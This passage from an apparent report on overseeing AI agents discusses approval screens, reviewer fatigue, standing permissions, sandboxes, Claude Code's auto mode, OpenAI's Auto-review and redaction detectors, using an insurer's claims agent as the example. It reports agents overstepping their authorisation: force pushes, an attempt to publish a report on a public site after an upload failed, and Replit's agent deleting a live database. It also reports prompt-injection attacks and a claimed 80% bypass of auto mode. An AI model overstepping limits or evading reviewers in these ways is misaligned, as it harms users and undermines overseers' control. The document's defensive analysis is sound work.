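Above the buttons, the screen could add: "If you approve, £6,400 will go to an account we have never paid before." It should also display Ms Hughes's phone number as recorded in the claims system, because a fraudster can put a phone number in an email too. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an interruption does little good when checking is hard work, and a supervisor who has to search three systems for a number may not bother to call.

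### Facts that the agent should not supply

The agent writes only the explanation in that request. Everything else comes from systems the agent cannot write to, because even an agent that nobody has misled can be wrong about what it did.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it showed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained two. In later studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on another 12 people. With the new display, participants found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and they were more confident that the agent was right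 when they missed an error.

A tidy summary can therefore do harm if it makes a reviewer feel she has checked something. Anthropic took a similar view when it designed its automated reviewer, which never receives the agent's messages because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action. Anthropic found that including those messages together with tool call results made the reviewer worse at judging actions that went too far.

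Information about a file's history also needs to come from a trustworthy source. Suppose the claims agent wants to email a garage a PDF that it compiled from a claim file containing a medical report. The request should show the reviewer that the PDF came from that file. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor outside the agent that records each call and tracks which files went into which others. In a test, it identified 69 of 80 violations that could be detected only from earlier steps, and 48 when they removed the links between files.

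Such a monitor will sometimes have gaps, perhaps because a tool doesn't report which files it read. The request should then list the attachment's origin as unknown, because a supervisor who saw no mention of the origin would reasonably assume there was nothing to worry about.

### When to batch requests

Batching works for similar, low-value actions that can wait, such as the 80 small refunds before the 5pm payment run. The software can help the reviewer compare them by grouping refunds that go to the same account and putting unusual amounts at the top. Each refund needs its own reject button, because otherwise a doubtful one would either hold up the other 79 or go through with them.

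Reviewing a list can cause fatigue too. A reviewer who reads 80 refunds in 12 minutes has nine seconds for each. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they let 40% of the agent's overreach through. It would be better for software to pick out the five or ten refunds that differ most from the rest, and for the reviewer to spend half the time on those.

Reviewers should handle changes of bank details one at a time, because each needs its own phone call and a page of ten with an "approve all" button would tempt anyone to skip some of the calls. Batching is also a poor choice when delay does harm, for instance if a claimant is stranded and waiting for the insurer to authorise a hire car.

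### Choosing reviewers

Knowledge of the work seems to help reviewers catch problems. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the direction is as expected. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The insurer should therefore choose reviewers who know claims, even if they have never used an agent.

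In the experiment by Li and colleagues, technical professionals were no more likely than other participants to notice the compromised agent after the static notice (6.8% compared with 9.6%). This may be because expertise helps people judge work but does not make them suspect the agent that produced it. An experienced supervisor could recognise a badly calculated payout at once and still not wonder whether the email behind it was genuine.

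Feedback might help with this. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice may account for some of the rise, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Still, it would take the insurer little effort to tell supervisors how the requests they approved turned out, including any frauds discovered weeks later.

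Supervisors also need to be free to reject requests. If the insurer sets a supervisor a monthly target for closed claims, every rejection counts against her. She is also less free to reject a request if she has to ask a manager first but can approve one alone.

### When to require two reviewers

Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two people each caught 13.6% of wrong actions and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 25%, fewer than one attentive reviewer who catches half. Their mistakes would probably be related, because some requests are harder to judge than others, which would lower that figure. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

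The earlier sum for the value of a review can also be used to decide whether a second one is worth its cost. For changes of bank details, we assumed that 1% are wrong and that a ten-minute, £4 review catches 90% of those, so one wrong change in ten gets past the first reviewer. If a second ten-minute review catches half of these, it pays for itself when more than £8,000 is at stake. If it catches only a tenth, because both reviewers believe the same convincing story, the threshold rises to £40,000. On these figures, one good review is enough for Ms Hughes's £6,400.

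The sum leaves out dishonest reviewers. A supervisor who wants to pay a friend will approve the friend's claim however good the screen is, and a second reviewer may be the only safeguard. The insurer should therefore require two people to approve its largest payouts and any change to the gate's rules.

The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and should ideally check something different. One reviewer could phone the claimant while the other compares the payout with the claim file. If the second reviewer's screen shows "already approved by J. Patel", the second review will often be a formality.

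### How many requests a team can review

Two minutes is a reasonable allowance for reading a request with five parts and looking up one fact. For the insurer, the choice is between reviewing all 400 outgoing messages, refunds and sensitive calls a day and reviewing only the 20 sensitive calls:

- 400 requests × 2 minutes = 800 minutes, or 13 hours 20 minutes.
- 20 requests × 2 minutes = 40 minutes.

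The first figure is nearly two people's full working day without breaks, and costs about £333. The second costs about £17. Some of the 20 will need a phone call, but even if each took ten minutes, the total would be 3 hours 20 minutes, a quarter of the time needed for 400 quick reviews.

The larger workload probably makes reviews worse as well. If two people split the 400 requests, 150 of each person's 200 come after the fiftieth, the point beyond which Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous requests. The testers saw all their prompts in a single session, so a lunch break might restore some of a reviewer's attention. But a supervisor who handles 20 requests a day stays well below 50.

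More informative screens also take more effort to review. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues rated the workload on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, giving the short description 27 and the two fullest screens 43 and 44. Most people could tolerate that 20 times a day, but with 400 requests waiting they would soon start to skim. At the pace of Yan's participants, one person could clear all 400 in 53 minutes, and a manager who looked only at the length of the queue would see no problem.

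Other people give up on approval altogether. Of the 290 damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that ran with automatic approval. Some users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. If the insurer doesn't have enough supervisors to spend two minutes on each request, it should send them fewer requests, because a longer queue will push them to read faster.

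## Asking less often: standing permissions, sandboxes and automated reviewers

The insurer can reduce the number of approval requests in three ways. A standing permission lets a class of actions run without a new request. A sandbox restricts the agent to certain files and network addresses, so it can work there without asking. An automated reviewer, like the one in Claude Code, takes over some or all of a person's decisions. Most of the evidence on all three comes from coding agents, whose users may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

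### Standing permissions

The rule that lets small refunds run is a standing permission, and somebody at the insurer worked out its limits. Other standing permissions start when someone clicks "don't ask again". Suppose a supervisor does this while approving a £775 payment to a garage. If the software records her click as permission for "payments to garages", she has allowed payments of any size to any garage, including one that a fraudster sets up next month.

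Many users of coding agents grant very broad permissions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking the user first. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code the agent writes. That code can delete a folder or upload a file, so an agent allowed to run Python can do almost anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limit. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

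By then 62% of users had gone further and either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

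Permissions tend to widen because people can add one with a click when a request interrupts them, but removing one means opening the settings for no immediate benefit. Of the 21 production systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, only two gave people any way to narrow permissions again. A "don't ask again" button also lets one person change the gate's rules in the middle of another task, although such a change should require two people's approval.

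The button could instead send a proposed rule to whoever looks after the gate. For the garage, it might look like this:

```
pay_garage(garage, amount, account)

run and notify, if
    garage is Northgate Motors
    and account is the one on file for this garage
    and amount is under £1,000
    and payments to it in the last 30 days, plus amount, are under £3,000
    and today is before 1 March
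otherwise
    wait for approval
```

The rule lapses after 1 March unless someone renews it. The gate can show whoever decides on renewal how often the agent used the rule and how much the agent paid out under it, and an unused rule can be left to expire.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces approval requests by making many actions harmless. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults in Codex. The agent has no network access, and the operating system typically limits what it can touch to the current project folder. It can edit code and run tests within those limits without asking, and needs approval only to go beyond them.

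Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, so the sandbox alone removed about 93% of the possible requests. This proportion depends heavily on the work and the settings.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI lists the folders its staff's agents may write to and the network destinations they may or may not reach, and it requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Like standing permissions, these lists can become too broad. The survey of 21 systems traces the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development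 work. Claude Code grants network access more narrowly. The agent names the hosts a command needs, and approval opens them for that command only.

A sandbox would remove few of the claims agent's approval requests. The agent could use it to calculate a settlement or to test a correction on a copy of the claims database, but a refund has to reach the real payment system and a letter has to reach the claimant. All 400 of the day's messages, refunds and sensitive calls would still have to leave the sandbox. The insurer should use one anyway, because it confines a misled agent to the tools the gateway controls.

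### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of an automated reviewer. Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which it handles a proposed action:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, so these commands still go to the reviewer.
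2. File reads and most edits inside the project folder run without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It does not receive the results of tool calls, because these may contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans the results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

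Withholding the results prevents the reviewer from checking whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it. In Ms Hughes's case, it would lack the most important fact about the request, which is that the new account number came from a stranger's email. Developers can supply such facts through a hook, much as the insurer's harness passes them to the gateway.

The automated reviewer cannot approve some actions. Anthropic designed it never to allow data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. By default, no mode automatically approves commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home directory. Tools whose makers marked them as needing a person's answer go straight to the user.

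The reviewer also blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and force pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history), but the user can lift many of these blocks by naming the specific danger. "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't specify the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. The user can also add restrictions, since the reviewer treats "don't push" as a reason to block. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction disappears if the harness shortens the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

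When auto mode blocks an action, the user gets a notification and the agent carries on. This often suits programming, where there may be a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

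If a claims agent is blocked from changing bank details, the insurer should send that first block to a supervisor rather than give the agent two more attempts before a person takes over. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a similar system before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

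### Auto mode's errors

Auto mode makes its decision in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's engineering account of March 2026 gives the error rates:

| | Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000 tested) |
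|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent goes beyond what the user authorised in order to finish the task. The second stage cuts wrongly blocked calls from 850 in 10,000 to 40 in 10,000, but lets through more of the dangerous ones. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

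In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

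*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where consent is especially unclear. Its 128 prompts made the user's goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

Part of the problem was that the reviewer did not see every action. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which are never sent to the reviewer, and agents sometimes used such an edit when the usual command was unavailable. A check at the target system would apply to both edits and commands. Even among the 160 actions it judged, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload, which seems right because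 their tasks were deliberately hard and ordinary use contains many easy cases.

Both sets of figures are for an early version of the reviewer. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also since given it more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer, but it reviews requests to act outside a sandbox. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, states that the feature changes who reviews a request and gives the agent no additional access.

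| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads and edits in the project folder | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that already need approval |
| Tool results | Withheld from the reviewer | Included where relevant |
| The agent's own messages | Withheld | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning withheld |
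| Limit on denials | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the turn |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of a synthetic set |

A turn is the agent's work on one message from the user. The miss rates don't show which reviewer is better, because the companies used different tests.

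The difference in what the reviewers receive is more informative. Auto-review could notice that an account number came from an incoming email. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and it relies on the model to ignore any instructions in it. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it denied 99.3% of injected actions that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Across all categories, including deletion and tampering with data, it denied 90.2%. OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

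In the sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped for the user in three, so people handled three requests instead of 720. The 99% approval rate is weak evidence that the reviews were good, as it would be for a human reviewer.

OpenAI lets a user override a denial in a fairly safe way. The user picks the denied action from a list and approves one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse it again. An insurer could copy this for supervisors who disagree with an automated block, because it settles the one case without creating a standing permission.

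### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for customers on Claude's Team plan. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and automated runs with no user present still start in Manual mode, where most actions need approval.

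Anthropic supported the August change with several measurements besides the experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Some of these measurements are more informative than others.

One analysis compares sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

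The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain more work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good. The flagging could also distort the result if a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, because the auto mode group would then include many sessions where nothing harmful happened.

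Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. Across the shared attacks and a separate set withheld from Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. At those rates, if the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would miss about 78, or nearly 8%, including about 18 that the old one had caught.

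The gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than memorise the examples. It doesn't show how well a person would have done on the same attacks. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. If each model faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160. The reviewer could therefore have prevented at most two attacks, a difference that could easily be chance.

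Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ajar* that whenever a model ignores an injected instruction, it never proposes the attacker's call, so the test doesn't show whether the gate would have allowed it. Their method presents calls that a task doesn't need directly to the gate. The five defences they tested, including auto mode, left widely different amounts of unneeded access open, which attack success rates could not have shown. The results changed somewhat when they asked the same questions again.

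The Trajectory Labs test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review. Of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### Does a person have to decide?

Wang, Li and Tian, who surveyed 21 systems, argue that human judgement is indispensable. They found that, as of April 2026, 16 let people set boundaries on the agent, 15 asked for approval while it ran, and 14 let people write policies. None used what the researchers call intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request. They concluded that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

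That picture is now out of date. Auto mode, which compares actions with what the user asked for, is now the default in a widely used product, and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. Even for April, the count of zero looks doubtful, because Ji and colleagues had published a test of auto mode at the start of that month. People still have a role in both products through written rules and limits on repeated denials, but the model now decides whether to allow most individual actions.

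The survey treats the industry's choices as one of five reasons for keeping people involved, and that reason is now much weaker. The other four don't depend on what companies do:

- Users' requests are often too vague to check an action against.
- Some facts about what a user wants appear nowhere in the conversation, so even a perfect model could not infer them.
- An attacker who can fool the agent's model may also be able to fool the reviewer's.
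- A person who states a wish directly is more reliable than a model that guesses it.

The first two hold up well, since Anthropic's analysis of its misses and the results of Ji and colleagues both point to uncertainty about consent. The third is partly right. Keeping tool results from the reviewer closes one route for an attacker, but Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

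The fourth is persuasive for a rule with exact limits but much less so for a click, because someone who approves a request without reading it has not expressed any wish about it. The users who allowed every Python command also stated their wishes directly, but probably few of them wanted everything that the rule permits.

Anthropic argues that approving requests out of habit is worse than relying on an imperfect automated reviewer. That is probably true for users who would otherwise skim every request or switch the checks off. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review each action carefully. Its August announcement compared auto mode with an average user, so the two statements are compatible. An insurer has to know how carefully its own reviewers check actions before it can apply either statement.

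The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm in the wrong hands. Later in August, Willison described an attack reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed it got past auto mode in 80% of attempts. In a few runs, auto mode then blocked the agent from stopping the harmful program. Willison agreed with Rehberger's advice to use a sandbox, restrict network access and keep credentials away from the agent.

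Willison has the better argument where access can be limited, because a reviewer can't mistakenly let the agent use a credential it doesn't have. Limiting access helps less with the claims agent's payments and letters, because the insurer bought the agent to handle them.

### Where the insurer could use an automated reviewer

The best use of an automated reviewer is to screen the 300 outgoing messages, because most of them go out with no check beyond a notification. Suppose 1% of them, or three a day, should not go out, and the reviewer sends every message it blocks to a supervisor.

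| | At Anthropic's error rates | At the rates Ji and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages stopped | 2.5 a day | 0.9 a day |
| Bad messages sent | 0.5 a day | 2.1 a day |
| Good messages held | 1.2 a day | 95 a day |

At Anthropic's rates, the supervisor would get about four requests a day on top of the 20 sensitive calls, and the reviewer would stop most of the bad letters. At the other rates, she would get nearly 100 extra requests, almost all for harmless letters, and most of the bad letters would still go out. Both sets of rates come from programming, so neither predicts how well the reviewer would handle insurance letters. The insurer could find out by testing the reviewer on a few weeks of past messages with known outcomes before letting it decide on new ones.

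The 20 sensitive calls should stay with the supervisor, because the most important check is a phone call to the claimant. Some of Anthropic's customers set similar limits. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or messages to other people. An insurer with a similar policy would need people to read all 300 letters, or would have to let the agent write fewer.

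## Finding the sensitive data in an agent's text

Protecting the data in the claims agent's 1,600 daily reads depends on the redaction gate, which has to find a sensitive value before it can mask it. In Ms Hughes's case, the gate had to find one name and one account number in a short email. A claim file is much harder to search because it may also name witnesses, describe injuries and include a scanned letter from a hospital.

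### Recall and over-redaction

If a detector misses a sensitive value, that value reaches the model. Recall is the share of sensitive values that the detector finds, so a detector that finds eight of the nine sensitive values in a file has a recall of 89%.

A detector can also over-redact, masking content that was not sensitive and that the task needed. If the gate masks the date of a crash, the agent can't check whether the policy was in force that day.

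Recall means little by itself, since a gate that masked every word would have perfect recall. Researchers therefore often also report precision, the share of masked items that were sensitive. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

### Four kinds of detector

Suppose a note in the claim file reads: "Maria Hughes says her brother-in-law, Tom Okafor, was driving. His number is 07700 900142. He has been off work with his back since the crash." The table shows which parts of the note each kind of detector would probably find.

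| In the note | Patterns | List of known people | Named-entity model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Hughes | No | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Tom Okafor | No | No | Usually | Usually |
| 07700 900142 | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Off work with his back | No | No | No | Possibly |

A pattern describes the format of a value, such as 11 digits starting with 07 for a UK mobile number. Patterns are fast and can take nearby text into account. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) mask a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so the years of someone's employment stay readable. But names have no fixed format, and the formats of other values vary by country. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRvL* that a pattern for US phone numbers does not fit British ones.

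The insurer already knows whose claim it is handling, so the gate can look up that person's name and search for it. Yashwant and colleagues search for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitals. This catches "MARIA HUGHES" in a heading and "Maria" in a sentence, but it can't catch a name like "Mr Okafor" until somebody adds him to the claims system. It can also mask ordinary words. For a claimant called May Park, it would mask "may" in "the driver may be liable" and "park" in "car park".

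A named-entity model learns from text in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise Mr Okafor as a person even if his name never appeared in its training text. Its mistakes are harder to predict than a pattern's. In work by Yashwant and colleagues, a model from the open-source library spaCy tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Garza and colleagues found that a model trained on English did poorly on Spanish.

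A language model can use the meaning of a whole passage, so it may be able to tell whether "Jordan" is a person or a country and recognise that the remark about Mr Okafor's back is health information. But the largest models usually run on another company's servers. If the insurer sends one of them an unmasked file to check, it makes the disclosure that the gate was meant to prevent. Garza and colleagues therefore favour open models, which an organisation can run on its own machines.

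Production systems often combine several kinds of detector, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026). If the gate masks whatever any detector finds, a value leaks only when all of them miss it. This also increases over-redaction, because the gate masks every detector's false alarms.

### Four designs on 100 résumés

Yashwant and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup measured what such combinations add. They generated 100 synthetic résumés for warehouse jobs, with an average length of 523 characters. Each résumé contained nine sensitive values that they scored and six business terms, such as skills and employers, that redaction had to leave intact.

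All four designs search for the job applicant's name and use at least some patterns. One uses only these methods, while the other three add a spaCy model, two of them through Presidio, Microsoft's toolkit for detecting personal data.

| Design | Sensitive values found | Business terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and the known name | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, with a few extra patterns | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
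| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The differences in speed hardly matter, because even the slowest design added only 0.41% to the 9,120 ms of a typical call to the language model. The researchers estimate that the fastest model-based design would take about 135 ms on a document ten times as long. At that rate, checking all 1,600 of the claims agent's daily reads would take less than four minutes.

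The average recall of 88.9% is misleading because the patterns left a name unmasked in every résumé. They missed 100 of the 900 values, and all 100 were referees' names, one per résumé. If the errors had been independent, the patterns would have masked all nine values in (8/9)⁹, or about 35%, of the résumés.

The insurer could have the same problem with witnesses. It should measure recall separately for each type of value and count how many documents leak nothing.

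Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back to pattern matching if the spaCy model fails to load, because leaking some names is better than leaking everything. That is true, but their results suggest the fallback would leak a name from nearly every document that mentions a second person. An insurer that can wait a few minutes should hold the file instead.

### Why the 100% will not carry over

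The three model-based designs had an easy test. All the résumés followed one layout, and the generator drew the names of the 100 referees from a list of five.

The designs got a perfect score for business terms largely because of a hand-made list of exceptions. The researchers listed words that spaCy had wrongly tagged as people, such as "pallet jack", which the designs would otherwise have masked. They then tested the designs on the same kind of résumé. Text from another business would produce different false alarms and require a new list.

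The list could also cause leaks, because any detected name that contains a listed word is left unmasked. If "jack" is on the list, the model would see the name of a referee called Jack Turner.

The researchers say the 100% applies only to this set of résumés, and they expect all four designs to miss some sensitive items in messy real text. Acharya and Shrestha (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, got very different results from similar tools on a more varied public dataset, where their patterns found 12.6% of the sensitive items and a smaller spaCy model found 6.0%.

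Those figures are probably too pessimistic because each tool was tested separately, on a dataset that contained many types of data neither tool looks for and some incorrect labels. Still, the gap between 6% and 100% shows how much measured recall depends on the text and labels used.

### When sensitivity depends on context

Whether a value is sensitive depends on its context. The same phone number can be harmless in a public directory and private in a medical record. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, privacy is a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits its setting, including who holds it, who receives it and why.

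Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) built *REDACTIONBENCH* on this idea. Its 200 documents come from 11 domains and include tax forms, medical notes, emails and server logs. About half are based on real documents. The researchers marked items as mandatory if a redactor should always mask them, and as contextual if the right choice depends on facts outside the document. The rest of the text is harmless.

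Their measure, the R-Score, works roughly like this:

```
                  mandatory items covered
R-Score = ---------------------------------------
              all mandatory items + penalties
```

Covering half of a mandatory item earns half a point. Each stretch of harmless text that the redactor masks adds one to the penalties, or two if it masks everything between two items. Masking a contextual item completely or leaving it alone normally doesn't affect the score, but masking only part of it brings a penalty.

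An R-Score of 0.58 therefore doesn't mean that a detector found 58% of the sensitive data. Suppose a letter has ten mandatory items. A detector that finds eight of them and masks four harmless phrases scores 8/14, or 0.57. Another that finds all ten but masks seven harmless phrases scores 10/17, or 0.59. The scores are nearly equal, but the first detector leaks two items and the second leaks none. An insurer choosing between them would need to know the recall of each.

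Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models. The best small model, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, averaged 0.58, and the best large general model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.71. The large models did better when the task was presented as a file edit, in which the model names the strings to replace, than when they were simply asked for a redaction. This design also makes sense for a gate, because ordinary software can then make the replacements and the model can't rewrite the rest of the document.

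They also asked 85 people to redact parts of the prose documents. The participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. The paper's abstract presents the 47.7% as agreement with the benchmark's labels, but it is the share of contextual items that people masked.

The share near one half seems to reflect different policies rather than shared uncertainty, since some participants masked nearly every contextual item and others hardly any. Two people who judged the same contextual item disagreed 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items and 10% for harmless text.

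A fixed rule that always masked contextual items would contradict about 52% of the participants' decisions, and one that never masked them would contradict about 48%. A more capable detector would not solve this, because people disagreed about what should be private. The insurer has to choose a policy, write it down, and measure its detector against it.

The insurer does have an advantage over the participants in RedactionBench, who see each document without being told who asked for it or who will receive it. The insurer's gate can be given both facts. Mr Okafor's injury may belong in a letter to his physiotherapist, but the garage doesn't need to know about it. A rule to mask injuries in anything sent to a garage is much easier to agree on than a rule to mask injuries in every document.

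### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that labels text instead of writing it. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can use it without sending unmasked text elsewhere. It reads the text once and estimates, for each token, whether it begins, continues or ends a sensitive item. A second step picks the most coherent sequence of labels, which makes the gate less likely to mask only half of a name. Developers can adjust that step to favour recall or precision.

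OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has a recall of 98.04% and a precision of 94.04% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark. The test left out the benchmark's categories that the filter has no label for. At that recall, if each of the claims agent's 1,600 reads contained nine sensitive values, the filter would miss about 280 values a day. If the errors were independent, about 16% of the reads would leak at least one value.

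Results on other data are worse. An outside evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), tested the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training. The model scored 0.855 on data from AI4Privacy, the publisher of PII-Masking-300k, but 0.559 on another synthetic set called Nemotron. GPT-4o, a much larger and older general model, led on medical, legal and financial text, with scores between 0.576 and 0.702. Part of the variation is probably because the datasets define personal data differently, which would also explain why a model can score best on the benchmark closest to its training.

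Privacy Filter has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers health, so in a claims department the filter might mask Mr Okafor's name and phone number but leave the remark about his back.

Adding a category requires further training, so the insurer can't do it through a setting. The training may not need much data. OpenAI reports that a small amount of training raised the F1 score from 54% to 96% on one specialised task.

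In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the date of a product launch. This looks like over-redaction, because the model card says the date category is for dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth. An agent that received the masked email could not say when the launch was. De Bourcy and colleagues advise companies to test the filter on their own kind of text and to keep human review for sensitive work such as medicine and finance.

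### Code, tables, images and access keys

Much of what an agent reads is text other than prose, such as program output, database records or logs. RedactionBench has separate scores for these.

| Kind of text | Privacy Filter | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Emails | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Data and settings files | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Terminal output | 0.40 | 0.60 |
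| Logs | 0.23 | 0.44 |

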